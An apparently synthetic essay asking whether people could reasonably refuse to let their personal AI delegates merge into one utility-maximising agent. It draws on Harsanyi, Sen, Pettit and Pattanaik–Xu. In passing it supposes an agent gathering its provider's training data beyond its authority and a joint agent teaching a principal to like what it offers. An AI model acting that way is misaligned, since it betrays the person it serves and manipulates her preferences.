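# The intrinsic value of self-determination as a reason to refuse a merged AI representative

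## Personal AI delegates, merging, and the argument for refusing

An AI delegate is a software agent that acts for only one person, its principal. It searches, negotiates, buys and perhaps votes in the principal's name. If everyone had such a delegate, the delegates could deal with one another as separate parties, or they could merge into a single agent that maximises an agreed weighted sum of their principals' utilities. A principal's utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for that person. There is a serious argument that merging, done properly, would leave every principal at least as well off.

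Some people might still refuse because they value self-determination, that is, making the decisions about their own lives, as distinct from having their lives go well. Much of the value of choosing is instrumental, since people who choose for themselves often get better results. This refusal rests instead on a supposed intrinsic value of choice, which remains even when the result is the same either way.

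### Why a delegate for every person

Products of roughly this kind exist. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal AI agent "built for everyone" that helps people meet their goals and offers ideas unprompted. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on digital markets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, defines AI agents broadly as autonomous systems that "perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals". A delegate is an agent with exactly one principal.

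A personal AI is a delegate, and more than a useful program, because it acts on its principal's authority. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an authorised agent needs no entitlement of its own. If a user may read a website, her agent may read it for her, because she is exercising her own entitlement through the agent. On this account, the authority stays with her throughout. In the same tradition, an agent that used the visit to collect training data for its model provider would overstep its authority and wrong its principal.

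One of several reasons writers give for wanting everyone to have a delegate is that it would make bargaining with other people easier. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little effort or expense, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator. It usually takes more, because people must find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, expects personal agents to remove most of that burden. In one example, a parent's agent takes account of the child's asthma and broadcasts a high price for diesel trucks entering the street. The truck's agent then calculates whether to pay or take another route. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, similarly describes agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate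 and verify on people's behalf.

Loyalty is another reason to have a personal delegate. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that agents controlled by large platforms would extend the platforms' surveillance of their users, whereas an agent on the user's side could get what she wants from a platform and spare her the targeted advertising. *Guardian Angels*, a 2026 essay by the writer Gwern, goes further and proposes a model that imitates one person's values and preferences. That person, the principal, would decide what is worth doing, like a chief executive, and leave the execution to the agents. Gwern also requires "mental sovereignty", meaning that the system must not steer its principal in any direction that does not derive from the principal.

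Some proposals give delegates a political role. Direct democracy fails because no citizen can study every bill, so Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would give each citizen an agent that reads every proposal and votes as its owner would. Owners could set how much freedom the agent has and intervene on particular matters. Lavi accepts that the scheme is "speculative", mainly because the people with the power to set it up would have to give that power away. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) forecast that AI will replace human labour and thought step by step, and that people will lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. They recommend delegates as one remedy, but in a later post, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit doubts that personal delegates could compete with better-equipped corporate ones.

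### Trading and merging

All these schemes keep the delegates separate. Krier does so on the principle that no central planner, human or artificial, could have the local knowledge that individuals have of their own circumstances. Even when Krier's agents work together, they stop well short of merging. For example, homeowners facing a developer pool their agents into a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and the club makes a single offer without anyone giving up a property right.

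Yet if delegates are useful mainly because they make bargaining easier, an arrangement with no bargaining might be better still. Dai (2008) made that case in *trade or merge?*, a short post to the SL4 mailing list, years before personal delegates were a practical prospect. Dai defines merging as building a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of two AIs' utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it.

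Dai begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise because the people who run a firm have their own aims and have to be monitored. Agency costs recur for as long as the firm exists, so either trading or merging can be the better choice for companies.

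On Dai's account, the balance of costs favours merging for AIs. The new agent has no private aims beyond the function its makers gave it, so the recurring agency costs disappear, whereas AIs that stayed separate would still face the costs of trading. Each original AI must verify once, during construction, that the new one will optimise the agreed function, but Dai thinks this is much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Dai concludes that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a "singleton", one agent in charge of everything. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might get nearly the same result by all adopting a common utility function, with a trusted third party to enforce the deal. This may stall when only two blocs are left, because nobody remains to act as the third party.

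It is uncertain whether real AI systems could do this. The post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs look less and less likely to have explicit utility functions, and that without them, merging two AIs is no better defined than merging two people. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai also remarked that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could seemingly not merge with one that does not. The argument for refusing assumes that merging is feasible, because otherwise there would be nothing to refuse.

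A more important difference is that Dai was writing about AIs with their own goals and property, and a delegate has neither. When delegates merge, the information and assets that change hands belong to their principals, and so does the authority to act. Each principal therefore has to decide whether to let her delegate merge.

### Why a joint agent would maximise a weighted sum

A weighted sum may look like an arbitrary way to combine what people want. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard reason for it in an article of 1955, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that give various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose that every person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities with each outcome counted by its probability. Suppose that the joint agent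 does so too. Suppose finally that the joint agent respects unanimity: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the joint agent. Then its utility function *u*₀ must have the form

*u*₀ = *θ*₁*u*₁ + *θ*₂*u*₂ + … + *θ*ₙ*u*ₙ + *γ*, with every *θ*ᵢ ≥ 0

where *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility function, *θ*ᵢ is that person's weight and *γ* is a constant that affects no ranking. The converse holds as well, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, set out: an agent with a function of this form always respects unanimity.

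Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Two people both like bananas most and coconuts least. One of them is to get an apple, the other a strawberry, and the question is how good that allocation is overall. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives both people their fruit, and tails gives both a coconut.
- Heads gives the first person the apple and the second a coconut. Tails gives the second person the strawberry and the first a coconut.

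Each person has the same 50% chance of getting their fruit in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and by unanimity the two tosses are equally good overall. Half the value of giving both people their fruit therefore equals half the value of giving only the apple plus half the value of giving only the strawberry. Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both is the sum of the two separate values. The sum needs weights because someone must decide how much moving one person from their worst outcome to their best matters compared with doing the same for the other.

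The post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the result to a single AI that serves all of humanity. (CEV, "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) It argues that an AI whose goal is anything other than a weighted sum, for instance one with an extra term for equality, may make a choice that everyone opposes. This is a strong reason to build a joint agent around a weighted sum, but it doesn't help in choosing the weights.

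### Why nobody need be worse off

The weights decide who gains. Take two principals, Ana and Ben, and suppose that a joint agent could follow any of three policies.

| | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate delegates | 70 | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| Joint agent, policy A | 80 | 65 | 72.5 | 74 |
| Joint agent, policy B | 50 | 100 | 75 | 70 |
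| Joint agent, policy C | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 73 |

With equal weights, the joint agent picks policy B, and Ana loses 20 by merging. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it picks policy A, and both Ana and Ben gain. Equal weights are not inherently fairer here, because Ana's and Ben's numbers have no common unit.

Suitable weights exist in general. The joint agent holds everything the separate delegates held, so it can at least do what they would have done, and it saves the resources they would have used on bargaining. Some policy therefore gives every principal at least as much as before, and at least one such policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative could improve on it for everybody at once. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a study of two parties who build one machine to serve them both, proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted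 sum of the parties' expected utilities. (It also extends the analysis to parties with different beliefs, where fixed weights no longer suffice.) The policy that leaves every principal at least as well off therefore maximises the weighted sum for some set of weights.

The proof shows that the weights exist, but the parties still have to find and agree on them. Critch expects them to fall back on separate machines if the bargaining is too hard.

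A commenter on the CEV post describes an awkward case. One agent wants the universe full of paperclips and the other wants it full of staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A joint agent with equal weights is indifferent between paperclips for certain, staples for certain and a fair coin toss between them, so it could give one side everything. With unequal weights, it would certainly give everything to the side with the greater weight. The commenters discuss tossing the coin first and then building an agent for the winner, which raises each side's chance from 30 to 50 per cent. The promise that nobody loses therefore applies only to expectations at the moment of agreement, and one side may still end up with nothing.

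### What the sum leaves out

Harsanyi's theorem starts from people's preferences over lotteries on outcomes. Each *u*ᵢ assigns a number to an outcome. If an outcome includes only how things turn out, Ana's function gives the same number to a life she chose and to an identical life that someone else chose for her. The argument for merging uses this measure when it concludes that she is at least as well off, and it assumes that people care only about outcomes. One could redefine outcomes to include who did the choosing, but that has its own difficulties.

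Ana's 70 and 80 could arise as follows. She is planning the next few years of her life, and her delegate has prepared five plans that differ in where she would live and what work she would do. She reads them and picks one. The best of the five is worth 70 to her, counting everything about how those years would go but not who picked the plan. After a merger, the joint agent, which can coordinate her plans with everyone else's, would give her a single plan worth 80 instead of a set to choose from.

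By the argument so far she should accept. The case for refusing has five premises:

1. Some people value deciding for its own sake.
2. They are not mistaken to do so.
3. A person with her own delegate still decides in the sense that matters.
4. Merging takes this away or reduces it.
5. Nothing that the joint agent delivers replaces it.

If all five are true, some people have a reason to refuse a merger even when the joint agent would serve their other goals better. This reason differs from distrust. If Ana had perfect proof that the joint agent would deliver the plan worth 80, she would no longer distrust it, but she would still have this reason to refuse.

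Every premise is open to challenge. Ana may want to keep her five plans only because she believes that she picks well, in which case choosing has only instrumental value for her and the better plan makup for losing it. She may value deciding for its own sake out of a habit that made sense when she couldn't rely on anyone else to choose for her. Her delegate may have discarded thousands of possible plans before she saw any, so her pick among the last five decides very little and she would lose little by giving it up. A joint agent might also offer her five plans. Or the extra ten units might open up other choices that she would care about more.

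Even if every premise holds, it follows only that Ana has a reason to refuse. By refusing she gives up ten units, and the premises don't establish whether deciding for herself is worth that much. She could reasonably turn down a plan worth 80 units and accept one worth 200.

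## What Sen meant by valuing freedom apart from outcomes

The case for refusing a merged AI representative assumes that some people value deciding for its own sake. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen spent several decades on what that could mean, and much of the later formal work builds on his. Sen wrote mainly about poverty, consumer theory and individual rights, but his distinctions also apply to a merger. One of them is a reason to accept the joint agent.

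### Taking away the options nobody would pick

Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, separates the instrumental value of choice from its intrinsic value with an example from consumer theory. A shopper's budget set is all the bundles of goods she could buy with her income at current prices. Economists usually value that set by the bundle she picks from it. If every other bundle became unavailable, she would have no choice left, yet by this measure she would be as well off as before. Anyone who thinks she has lost something must believe that the set was worth something in itself.

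Write *u*(*x*) for the worth of an option *x*, and *V*(*A*) for the worth of having the menu *A*. If choice has only instrumental value, then

*V*(*A*) = the largest *u*(*x*) among all *x* in *A*

and removing any option except the best one changes nothing. If choice also has intrinsic value, *V*(*A*) can be larger than this. By the formula, Ana's five plans are worth 70, because the best of them is worth 70, and they would still be worth 70 if her delegate deleted the other four. Now suppose that picking the plan herself is worth a further amount *c* to her, and that the two amounts can simply be added. Keeping her delegate is then worth 70 + *c*, against 80 for the plan that the joint agent would hand her. Refusing is the better choice only if *c* is more than 10, and Sen's example gives no guide to its size.

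Sen also separates three questions that economists tend to conflate: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom matters to her well-being, and how much it should count in judging what is good for society. Some economists assume that changing a person's options cannot affect her freedom unless it changes what she picks. Sen calls this a non sequitur, because it draws a conclusion about how much freedom she has from a claim about her interests. People who argue hastily for refusing a joint agent make the opposite mistake when they infer from a loss of freedom that a person is worse off. If the joint agent gives Ana one plan where she used to have five, she has less freedom of choice, but that alone does not show that she is worse off.

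The intrinsic view has had supporters with very different politics. Sen reads James Buchanan and Karl Marx, who agreed about little else, as both valuing freedom as more than a means. By contrast, he reads Milton Friedman as defending free markets mainly because they are productive, and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner as defending individual choice for its effects on the allocation of resources. Sen also cites John Hicks's point that economists in Adam Smith's tradition treated efficiency as only a secondary argument for economic freedom. This history doesn't prove the intrinsic view right, but it makes the view harder to dismiss as eccentric.

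In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, a set of lectures published in 1985, Sen also argues that we can look at a person in terms of her well-being or her agency, and that neither view can be reduced to the other. Agency concerns the aims she sets herself and acts on, whether or not they benefit her. A merger could therefore raise Ana's well-being and still diminish her agency.

### Fasting and starving

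Sen's best-known example compares a person who is fasting, though she has food, with a person who is starving because she has none. Both eat nothing, but a person can fast only if she is able to eat. Someone may prefer fasting to eating normally and still not want to go hungry for lack of food. If her food disappears, she loses something that matters to her, even though she was never going to eat it.

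Sen concludes that a full description of what a person does should include the options that she turned down. The notation is *x*/*S*, meaning that she chooses *x* from the menu *S*. If the menu shrinks to *T* and she still ends up with *x*, what she now has is *x*/*T*, which is a different thing and may be worth less to her. Sen calls descriptions of this kind "refined functionings", where a functioning is anything that a person does or is. (Economists later developed the same idea as a theory of preferences over pairs, written (*x*, *A*), as Suzumura and Xu (2006), in *Consequentialism and Non-Consequentialism*, do.)

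Sen also suggests another way to put choice into the description, which is to count choosing itself as a valuable activity. He regards the difference between the two approaches as largely a matter of form, but it may matter more for a merger. If choosing is one valuable activity among many, Ana could let the joint agent plan her career and still make choices in her friendships or her garden. But if she values living by a plan that she picked over others, making choices elsewhere would not make up for losing that.

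The example may not generalise far. The point of a fast is sacrifice, and as Sen observes, people can't deny themselves something they never had the chance to take. Most activities depend less on the alternatives. Porridge, for example, is much the same breakfast whether or not there was toast. Even the person fasting only needs to have been able to eat a proper meal. Ten more brands of soup in the cupboard would add nothing, which is one reason Sen objects to measuring freedom by counting options. Ana's plan for the next few years falls between these two cases. The town she lives in would be the same whoever decided she should live there, but she may want to be able to say that she chose this life and answers for it, which she can say only if she could have chosen another. The example shows that some goods require a choice, and Ana has to judge whether her own plan is one of them.

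Refined descriptions also have a drawback. Economists commonly test whether choices are consistent with Property α, the rule that a person who picks *x* from a menu should also pick *x* from any smaller menu that still contains it. Sen imagines breaking this rule for an understandable reason. Given a free choice, he would read *The Times*. If the government banned every other newspaper, he might choose a banned one instead, and if that were impossible, no newspaper at all.

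This reader violates Property α if the options are described in the ordinary way. Refined descriptions remove the violation, because they make *The Times* chosen freely and *The Times* as the only permitted paper different options. But then the rule never applies, since changing the menu always changes the options on it. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the argument for merging by redefining outcomes to include who did the choosing. If every change of menu produces new outcomes, a joint agent can infer much less from Ana's past choices about what she would want next.

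Like Ana, the newspaper reader turns down what he would have picked, once it is all he can have. But he may be defying a censor, and a joint agent that offers Ana a good plan is not censoring her.

### How an outcome comes about

Sen later made the point more generally, in the article *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) and in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), by distinguishing two kinds of outcome. A culmination outcome is only what finally happens. A comprehensive outcome also includes how it happened, including what people did and who did it. In Sen's example, a guest at a long party would like to have the most comfortable chair. The guest would be glad if someone assigned it to them, but would not want to run for it ahead of the others. The culmination outcome is the same either way, because the guest spends the evening in the chair, but the comprehensive outcomes differ and the guest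 likes only the one in which the chair was assigned.

The example counts against refusing a merger, because this guest is happier when somebody else decides. A principal who hates competing with the neighbours for scarce school places might welcome a joint agent for that reason. Counting the process as part of the outcome allows for Ana's wish to choose for herself, but equally for another person's wish to be spared the choice.

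The same idea helps explain why Ana's wish need not be irrational or self-important, even though it concerns who decides and not how good the decision is. *The Idea of Justice* discusses Arjuna, a warrior in the Hindu epic the *Mahabharata* who hesitates before a battle he has a duty to fight. He is troubled by how many people will die, but also because he would do much of the killing himself and some of the dead would be his relatives. Sen argues that it would be arbitrary to demand that people with different roles in an event value it in the same way. So it can matter to Ana that she decides, even if it matters to nobody else.

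Under Harsanyi's theorem, each principal's utility function may rank outcomes differently, so Ana's may give extra weight to a plan that she chose herself. But the joint agent cannot give her such a plan by choosing on her behalf, however well it chooses.

### Opportunity and process

In the essays collected as *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen divides freedom into two aspects. The opportunity aspect is a person's real ability to achieve things she values. The process aspect concerns how decisions come about, including whether she makes them herself and whether other people interfere.

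*The Idea of Justice* illustrates this with a man called Kim, who wants to spend Sunday at home. In the first version, he does. In the second, thugs drag him outside and dump him in a gutter, which damages both the opportunity and the process aspects of his freedom. In the third, the thugs order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him if he leaves. He still spends Sunday at home, but the process aspect of his freedom has suffered because the decision is no longer his. Whether he has also lost opportunity depends on how broadly we define it. He has lost none if we count only his ability to do what he would choose, but a good deal if we also count the other things he might have done.

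The opportunity aspect favours merging if it is applied narrowly, since the value of Ana's best available plan rises from 70 to 80. It doesn't clearly favour either choice if it is applied broadly, because her best plan improves but she has fewer plans to choose from. The process aspect gives her a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how good the new plan is.

Sen comes closest to the case of a merger in *Development as Freedom* (1999), which argues against valuing markets only for the prosperity they bring. Suppose a dictator made every decision about production and consumption, and each person ended up with the same job, income and goods as in a free market. Sen thinks people would still have good reason to prefer the market, in which they decide for themselves where to work and what to buy.

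This is close to Ana's reason, but the comparison makes her case look stronger than it is. People under a dictator obey orders, and many of us would resent that even if we never wanted to do anything the orders forbade. Kim also acts under a threat. But a joint agent could give Ana her plan without commanding or threatening anyone, so her reason supports refusal only if losing the decision matters even without commands or threats.

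### Getting what one would have chosen

Sen has also argued that a person can be free in an important sense without making the decision. In 1983 Sen wrote that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate". The argument comes from the debate over Sen's "liberal paradox", a result about conflicts between individual rights and unanimous preferences. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001), a philosopher's defence of Sen, quotes the main passages. In one, doctors know that an unconscious patient would refuse a certain treatment, so they withhold it, although they believe that this lowers the chances of recovery. Sen thinks that the doctors have respected the patient's liberty, even though the patient decided nothing. Another example is a person who doesn't want to be mugged. She is freer if the police keep the streets safe, even though they control what happens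 and she does not.

Sen came to call this "effective freedom", or effective power, as opposed to exercising control oneself. A person has it when things go as she would choose, and do so because she would choose it, no matter who exercises the control.

This helps defenders of merging. If Ana could compare the joint agent's plan with her own five, she would presumably choose the joint agent's. If the joint agent gives her this plan because she would choose it, she loses control over the matter but keeps her effective freedom. Her effective freedom may even increase, because she now gets something that she would have chosen all along but that her delegate could not arrange. Anyone who cites Sen in favour of refusing must explain why control should matter when effective freedom is not reduced.

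Effective freedom is a demanding standard, however, and a joint agent would not always meet it. The agent maximises a weighted sum, and Ana's preferences are only one term in it. In the earlier example, Ana has a weight of 0.6 and Ben has 0.4. If Ana came to prefer a different plan by 10 units, the joint agent would switch to it only if Ben lost less than 15 units, because 0.6 × 10 equals 0.4 × 15. With billions of principals, many other people's losses could outweigh her gain. A joint agent can therefore serve Ana well overall without doing what she would have chosen in a particular case. This does not give separate delegates a decisive advantage, because they also have to take other people into account.

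### Being well served and being free

In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen had stretched the word "freedom" too far. According to Pettit, Cohen argued that Sen often finds freedom where a person's preference merely happens to be satisfied. The police example is open to this charge because the police would patrol whether or not this particular resident minded being mugged. It seems more accurate to say that they serve her well than that they make her free.

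Pettit agrees that satisfaction alone is not freedom, but replies that the police do respond to her preference in a way. They act as they do because citizens in general want safe streets, and citizens would force them to change if they ignored that preference. This is a fair description of democratic policing, but it leaves any one resident with very little power. If she alone wanted the patrols to stop, they would continue. Pettit concedes that this kind of freedom is only modest and collective. A joint agent serving billions of people would give Ana much the same kind of freedom.

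Pettit strengthens Sen's idea with two conditions. First, a person must be able to get what she prefers, whatever her preference is. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by coming to like prison. Sen accepts this condition. Pettit's second condition is that her success must not depend on anybody's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, on a whim, gives poor subjects excellent food, schools and medical care. The ruler doesn't mind if people decline these benefits, and will probably go on providing them. Pettit argues that the subjects still lack freedom in these matters, because the ruler could stop at any time. The arrangement looks even worse if they have to flatter the ruler to keep it going. Cohen, by contrast, held that a person has access to whatever she actually has, no matter how she came to have it.

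Unlike this ruler, a joint agent has no whims, and if its makers built it correctly, it is bound to the agreed sum. But Pettit thinks that people who leave matters to others keep "virtual" control only if they can revise the arrangement when it stops suiting them. In Dai's version of merging, the new agent receives all the assets, so the principals might be unable to revise anything. That is a strong reason to be wary of a merger, but the objection is to dependence. It would be much weaker if the principals kept a secure power to dissolve the joint agent, yet Ana might still want to pick her own plan.

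Sen does not go as far as Ana. In a 1993 essay, Cohen accused him of an "athletic" picture of the good life, in which benefits count only if people obtain them by their own active choice. Sen denied this in a reply that Pettit quotes, calling it a mistake to think of achievements "only in terms of active choice by oneself". Other people's choices and public policy can greatly enlarge what a person is able to do. The philosopher Richard Arneson and like-minded critics, as Pettit presents them, object more bluntly that the freedom to turn down a good life is a luxury if protecting it leaves people worse off overall. Pettit thinks an appeal to choice alone is unlikely to persuade them, so he relies on the example of the ruler. Ana cannot rely on it in the same way, because her reason is supposed to hold even when she has nothing to fear from the joint agent.

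A person can have effective freedom without control, even within a single day. Suppose Ana means to fast on Friday. The joint agent foresees this and sends no food to her home, but it would have sent dinner if it had foreseen that she would want it. She has effective freedom, because what arrives depends on what she would choose. But she lacks control, because on Friday evening her kitchen is empty and nothing she decides then will put food in it. She goes without food, as she intended, but she is not fasting, because she does not have the option to eat.

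Effective freedom therefore gives Ana no reason to refuse a joint agent that reliably does what she would have chosen, and may give her a reason to accept one. Sen's work supports refusal through the process aspect of freedom, which includes control over one's own decisions, and through the idea that a life she chose from several differs from the same life given to her by someone else.

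## Measuring freedom by counting options: the Pattanaik–Xu theorem

Sen's case for the intrinsic value of choice leaves open how to measure the amount of choice a menu offers. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that, under three plausible assumptions, the only possible measure is the number of options on the menu. By that measure, Ana loses freedom if a merger cuts her five plans to one, but gains freedom if the joint agent gives her eight.

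Economists have since proposed other measures, and these are easier to compare if Ana's plans have some content. Suppose she is a nurse, and her delegate has prepared these five:

| Plan | Hours a week | Worth to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse in a seaside town | 40 | 70 |
| Nurse in the next town along the coast | 40 | 68 |
| Hospital manager in the capital | 55 | 60 |
| School nurse in a mountain village | 20 | 50 |
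| Night nurse in the capital | 50 | 30 |

The joint agent's plan, worth 80, is the same seaside job at the same pay for 36 hours a week. The joint agent can offer this because it also plans for the other nurses and can rearrange everyone's shifts.

### Choice as a means

The traditional way to rank menus is by their best option, as in the formula for Sen's shopper. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, consider this natural for a person who cares only about what she ends up with. Under this ranking, if menu *A* is at least as good as menu *B*, adding all of *B*'s options to *A* brings no improvement. The economist David Kreps identified this property, and every complete and transitive ranking that has it orders menus by their best option, as Ryan (2012) explains in *Freedom of Opportunity*. The joint agent's single plan, worth 80, therefore ranks above Ana's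 five, the best of which is worth 70, and having all six would be no better than having the joint agent's plan alone.

In the same 1979 paper, Kreps explained why someone who cares only about results may still want a larger menu. She may have to pick the menu now and the option later, without knowing what she will want by then. The menu is then worth

*V*(*A*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*)

where *s* is a taste she may turn out to have, *p*(*s*) is its probability, and the maximum is over the options *x* in *A*.

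Suppose Ana is equally likely to keep her present tastes or come to care mostly about free time. With the new tastes, the village plan would be worth 90 to her, the joint agent's plan 45, and the rest of her own plans less than that. Her five plans together are worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 80, because she can take the seaside job if her tastes stay the same and the village job if they change. The joint agent's plan is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45 = 62.5.

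On these numbers, Ana should keep her own delegate, but only because her menu insures her against a change of mind. If a joint agent waited to see what she wanted and could still provide the village job, she would get 80 or 90 with equal probability, an average of 85, without needing a menu.

Kreps's work also makes intrinsic value hard to detect. Suppose a ranking of menus has no ties and always places a menu above any smaller menu it contains. Kreps showed that some set of possible tastes, with suitable probabilities, would produce exactly that ranking. So if Ana always prefers more plans to fewer, uncertainty about her future tastes could explain it, and her preferences among menus cannot prove that she values choice for itself.

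### Three axioms and a proof

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, left preferences out entirely. According to Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, they thought that the intrinsic value of freedom should not depend on the utility of the options. Write *A* ≿ *B* for "*A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*", *A* ≻ *B* for "more freedom" and *A* ∼ *B* for "the same freedom". Their three axioms are:

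1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {*x*} ∼ {*y*} for all options *x* and *y*. A menu with one option offers no choice, whatever the option is.
2. Monotonicity: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*} whenever *x* and *y* are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Independence: if *x* is on neither menu, then *A* ≿ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*x*} ≿ *B* ∪ {*x*}. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change their ranking.

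They also assume that the ranking is transitive, so that if *A* ≿ *B* and *B* ≿ *C*, then *A* ≿ *C*. The proof needs only a few small menus.

By indifference between no-choice situations, {*a*} ∼ {*b*}. By independence, adding *c* to both menus gives {*a*, *c*} ∼ {*b*, *c*}, and then adding *d* gives {*a*, *c*, *d*} ∼ {*b*, *c*, *d*}. In general, swapping an option on a menu for one that is not on it leaves the amount of freedom unchanged.

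Now take two menus with nothing in common, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. Swapping *a* for *c* gives {*a*, *b*} ∼ {*c*, *b*}, and swapping *b* for *d* gives {*c*, *b*} ∼ {*c*, *d*}. By transitivity, {*a*, *b*} ∼ {*c*, *d*}. The same argument works for larger menus, with more swaps, so any two menus of the same size offer the same freedom.

Menus of different sizes remain. By monotonicity, {*a*, *b*} ≻ {*a*}. Adding *c* to both gives {*a*, *b*, *c*} ≻ {*a*, *c*}, so three options offer more freedom than two of them. Any other pair, such as {*d*, *e*}, offers the same freedom as {*a*, *c*}, so {*a*, *b*, *c*} ≻ {*d*, *e*} too. The same reasoning works at every size, and the only ranking left is

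*A* ≿ *B* exactly when |*A*| ≥ |*B*|

where |*A*| is the number of options in *A*.

Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this rule, which they call "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options" in their own summary. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they saw the result as a sort of impossibility theorem, because the conclusion is too crude to accept and at least one axiom must therefore be rejected.

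Counting options doesn't have to express an intrinsic value either. Suppose there are *n* possible plans, and Ana thinks each is equally likely to turn out to be the only one she wants. If that plan would be worth 1 to her and the others nothing, Kreps's formula gives a menu *A* the value |*A*|/*n*, so it ranks menus by size. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) makes a similar point about a measure Kenneth Arrow proposed, which can reduce to counting when every possible preference ordering is equally likely. Someone who knew nothing about her future tastes might therefore count options purely as a means to good results.

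### Bad options and near-duplicates

Sen objected that counting options ignores preferences. In one of his examples, he wants to walk home from the office. He has one option whether he may only walk normally or only hop on one leg, so counting makes him equally free in both cases, which he finds absurd. By the same rule, three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three good ones, and Ana would be just as free with five jobs she hated. Sen's example also casts doubt on monotonicity, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

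One reply to Sen is van Hees's view that preferences help determine what freedom is worth but not how much of it there is. A person who can only hop and a person who can only walk both lack a choice, even if one of them minds more. This is a reasonable defence of counting as a measure of how much freedom someone has, but it does not help Ana, because her case for refusing depends on what her freedom is worth.

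Klemisch-Ahlert drops indifference between no-choice situations and keeps the other two axioms. We can then rank menus by giving each option its own positive weight and adding up the weights. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that all such rankings agree on two menus only when one menu contains the other. Ana's five plans and the joint agent's single plan have no option in common, so either menu could rank higher, depending on the weights. But if the joint agent kept her five plans and added new ones, the merger would rank higher under every choice of weights.

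Pattanaik and Xu themselves raised the other main objection, that their measure ignores how similar the options are. Their axioms imply that someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both people are also given a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free, but a train and a red car offer more of a choice than a blue car and a red one. In Ana's case, the two coastal jobs are almost the same, yet each counts as a full option. A delegate could double her measured freedom by listing every job twice, with a different flat each time.

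### Counting what a reasonable person might choose

Sen's objection suggests counting only the options worth having, but it matters whose preferences decide that. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, illustrates a problem with using a person's own preferences. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but he comes to prefer farming after a new government bans medical education. If we count only the options he now likes best, he is as free as he was before the ban. A joint agent could exploit such a measure by teaching Ana to like whatever it gave her.

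Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had proposed a different standard in 1982, based on the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. An option is significant if at least one such person would prefer it to everything else on the menu. Jones and Sugden proved that no transitive ranking can combine indifference between no-choice situations with two principles that seem natural: adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. The result holds provided that there are two options of which every reasonable person prefers the same one.

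Sen's example of the journey home shows why. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Adding walking to a menu that contains only hopping is significant, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Neither single-option menu offers a choice, so {hop} ∼ {walk}. Adding hopping to a menu that contains only walking is insignificant, so {walk} ∼ {walk, hop}. Together, these rankings imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself.

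In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu used reasonable preferences to fix their measure. Barberà and colleagues describe two versions. The simple version counts the options on a menu that some reasonable person would rank first. Suppose reasonable people in Ana's position might care most about living by the sea, a career or free time. They would pick the seaside job, the manager's job and the village job respectively, so her five plans count as three and the joint agent's one plan counts as one.

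The simple version still gives hopping and walking one point each. Pattanaik and Xu's stricter version compares two menus and removes any option if every reasonable person could find something better on the other menu. Hopping then scores nothing against walking. Ana's seaside job is also removed, because everyone would prefer the same job with shorter hours. But career-minded people would choose the manager's job, and people who want free time would choose the village, so her menu scores two against one for the joint agent's plan.

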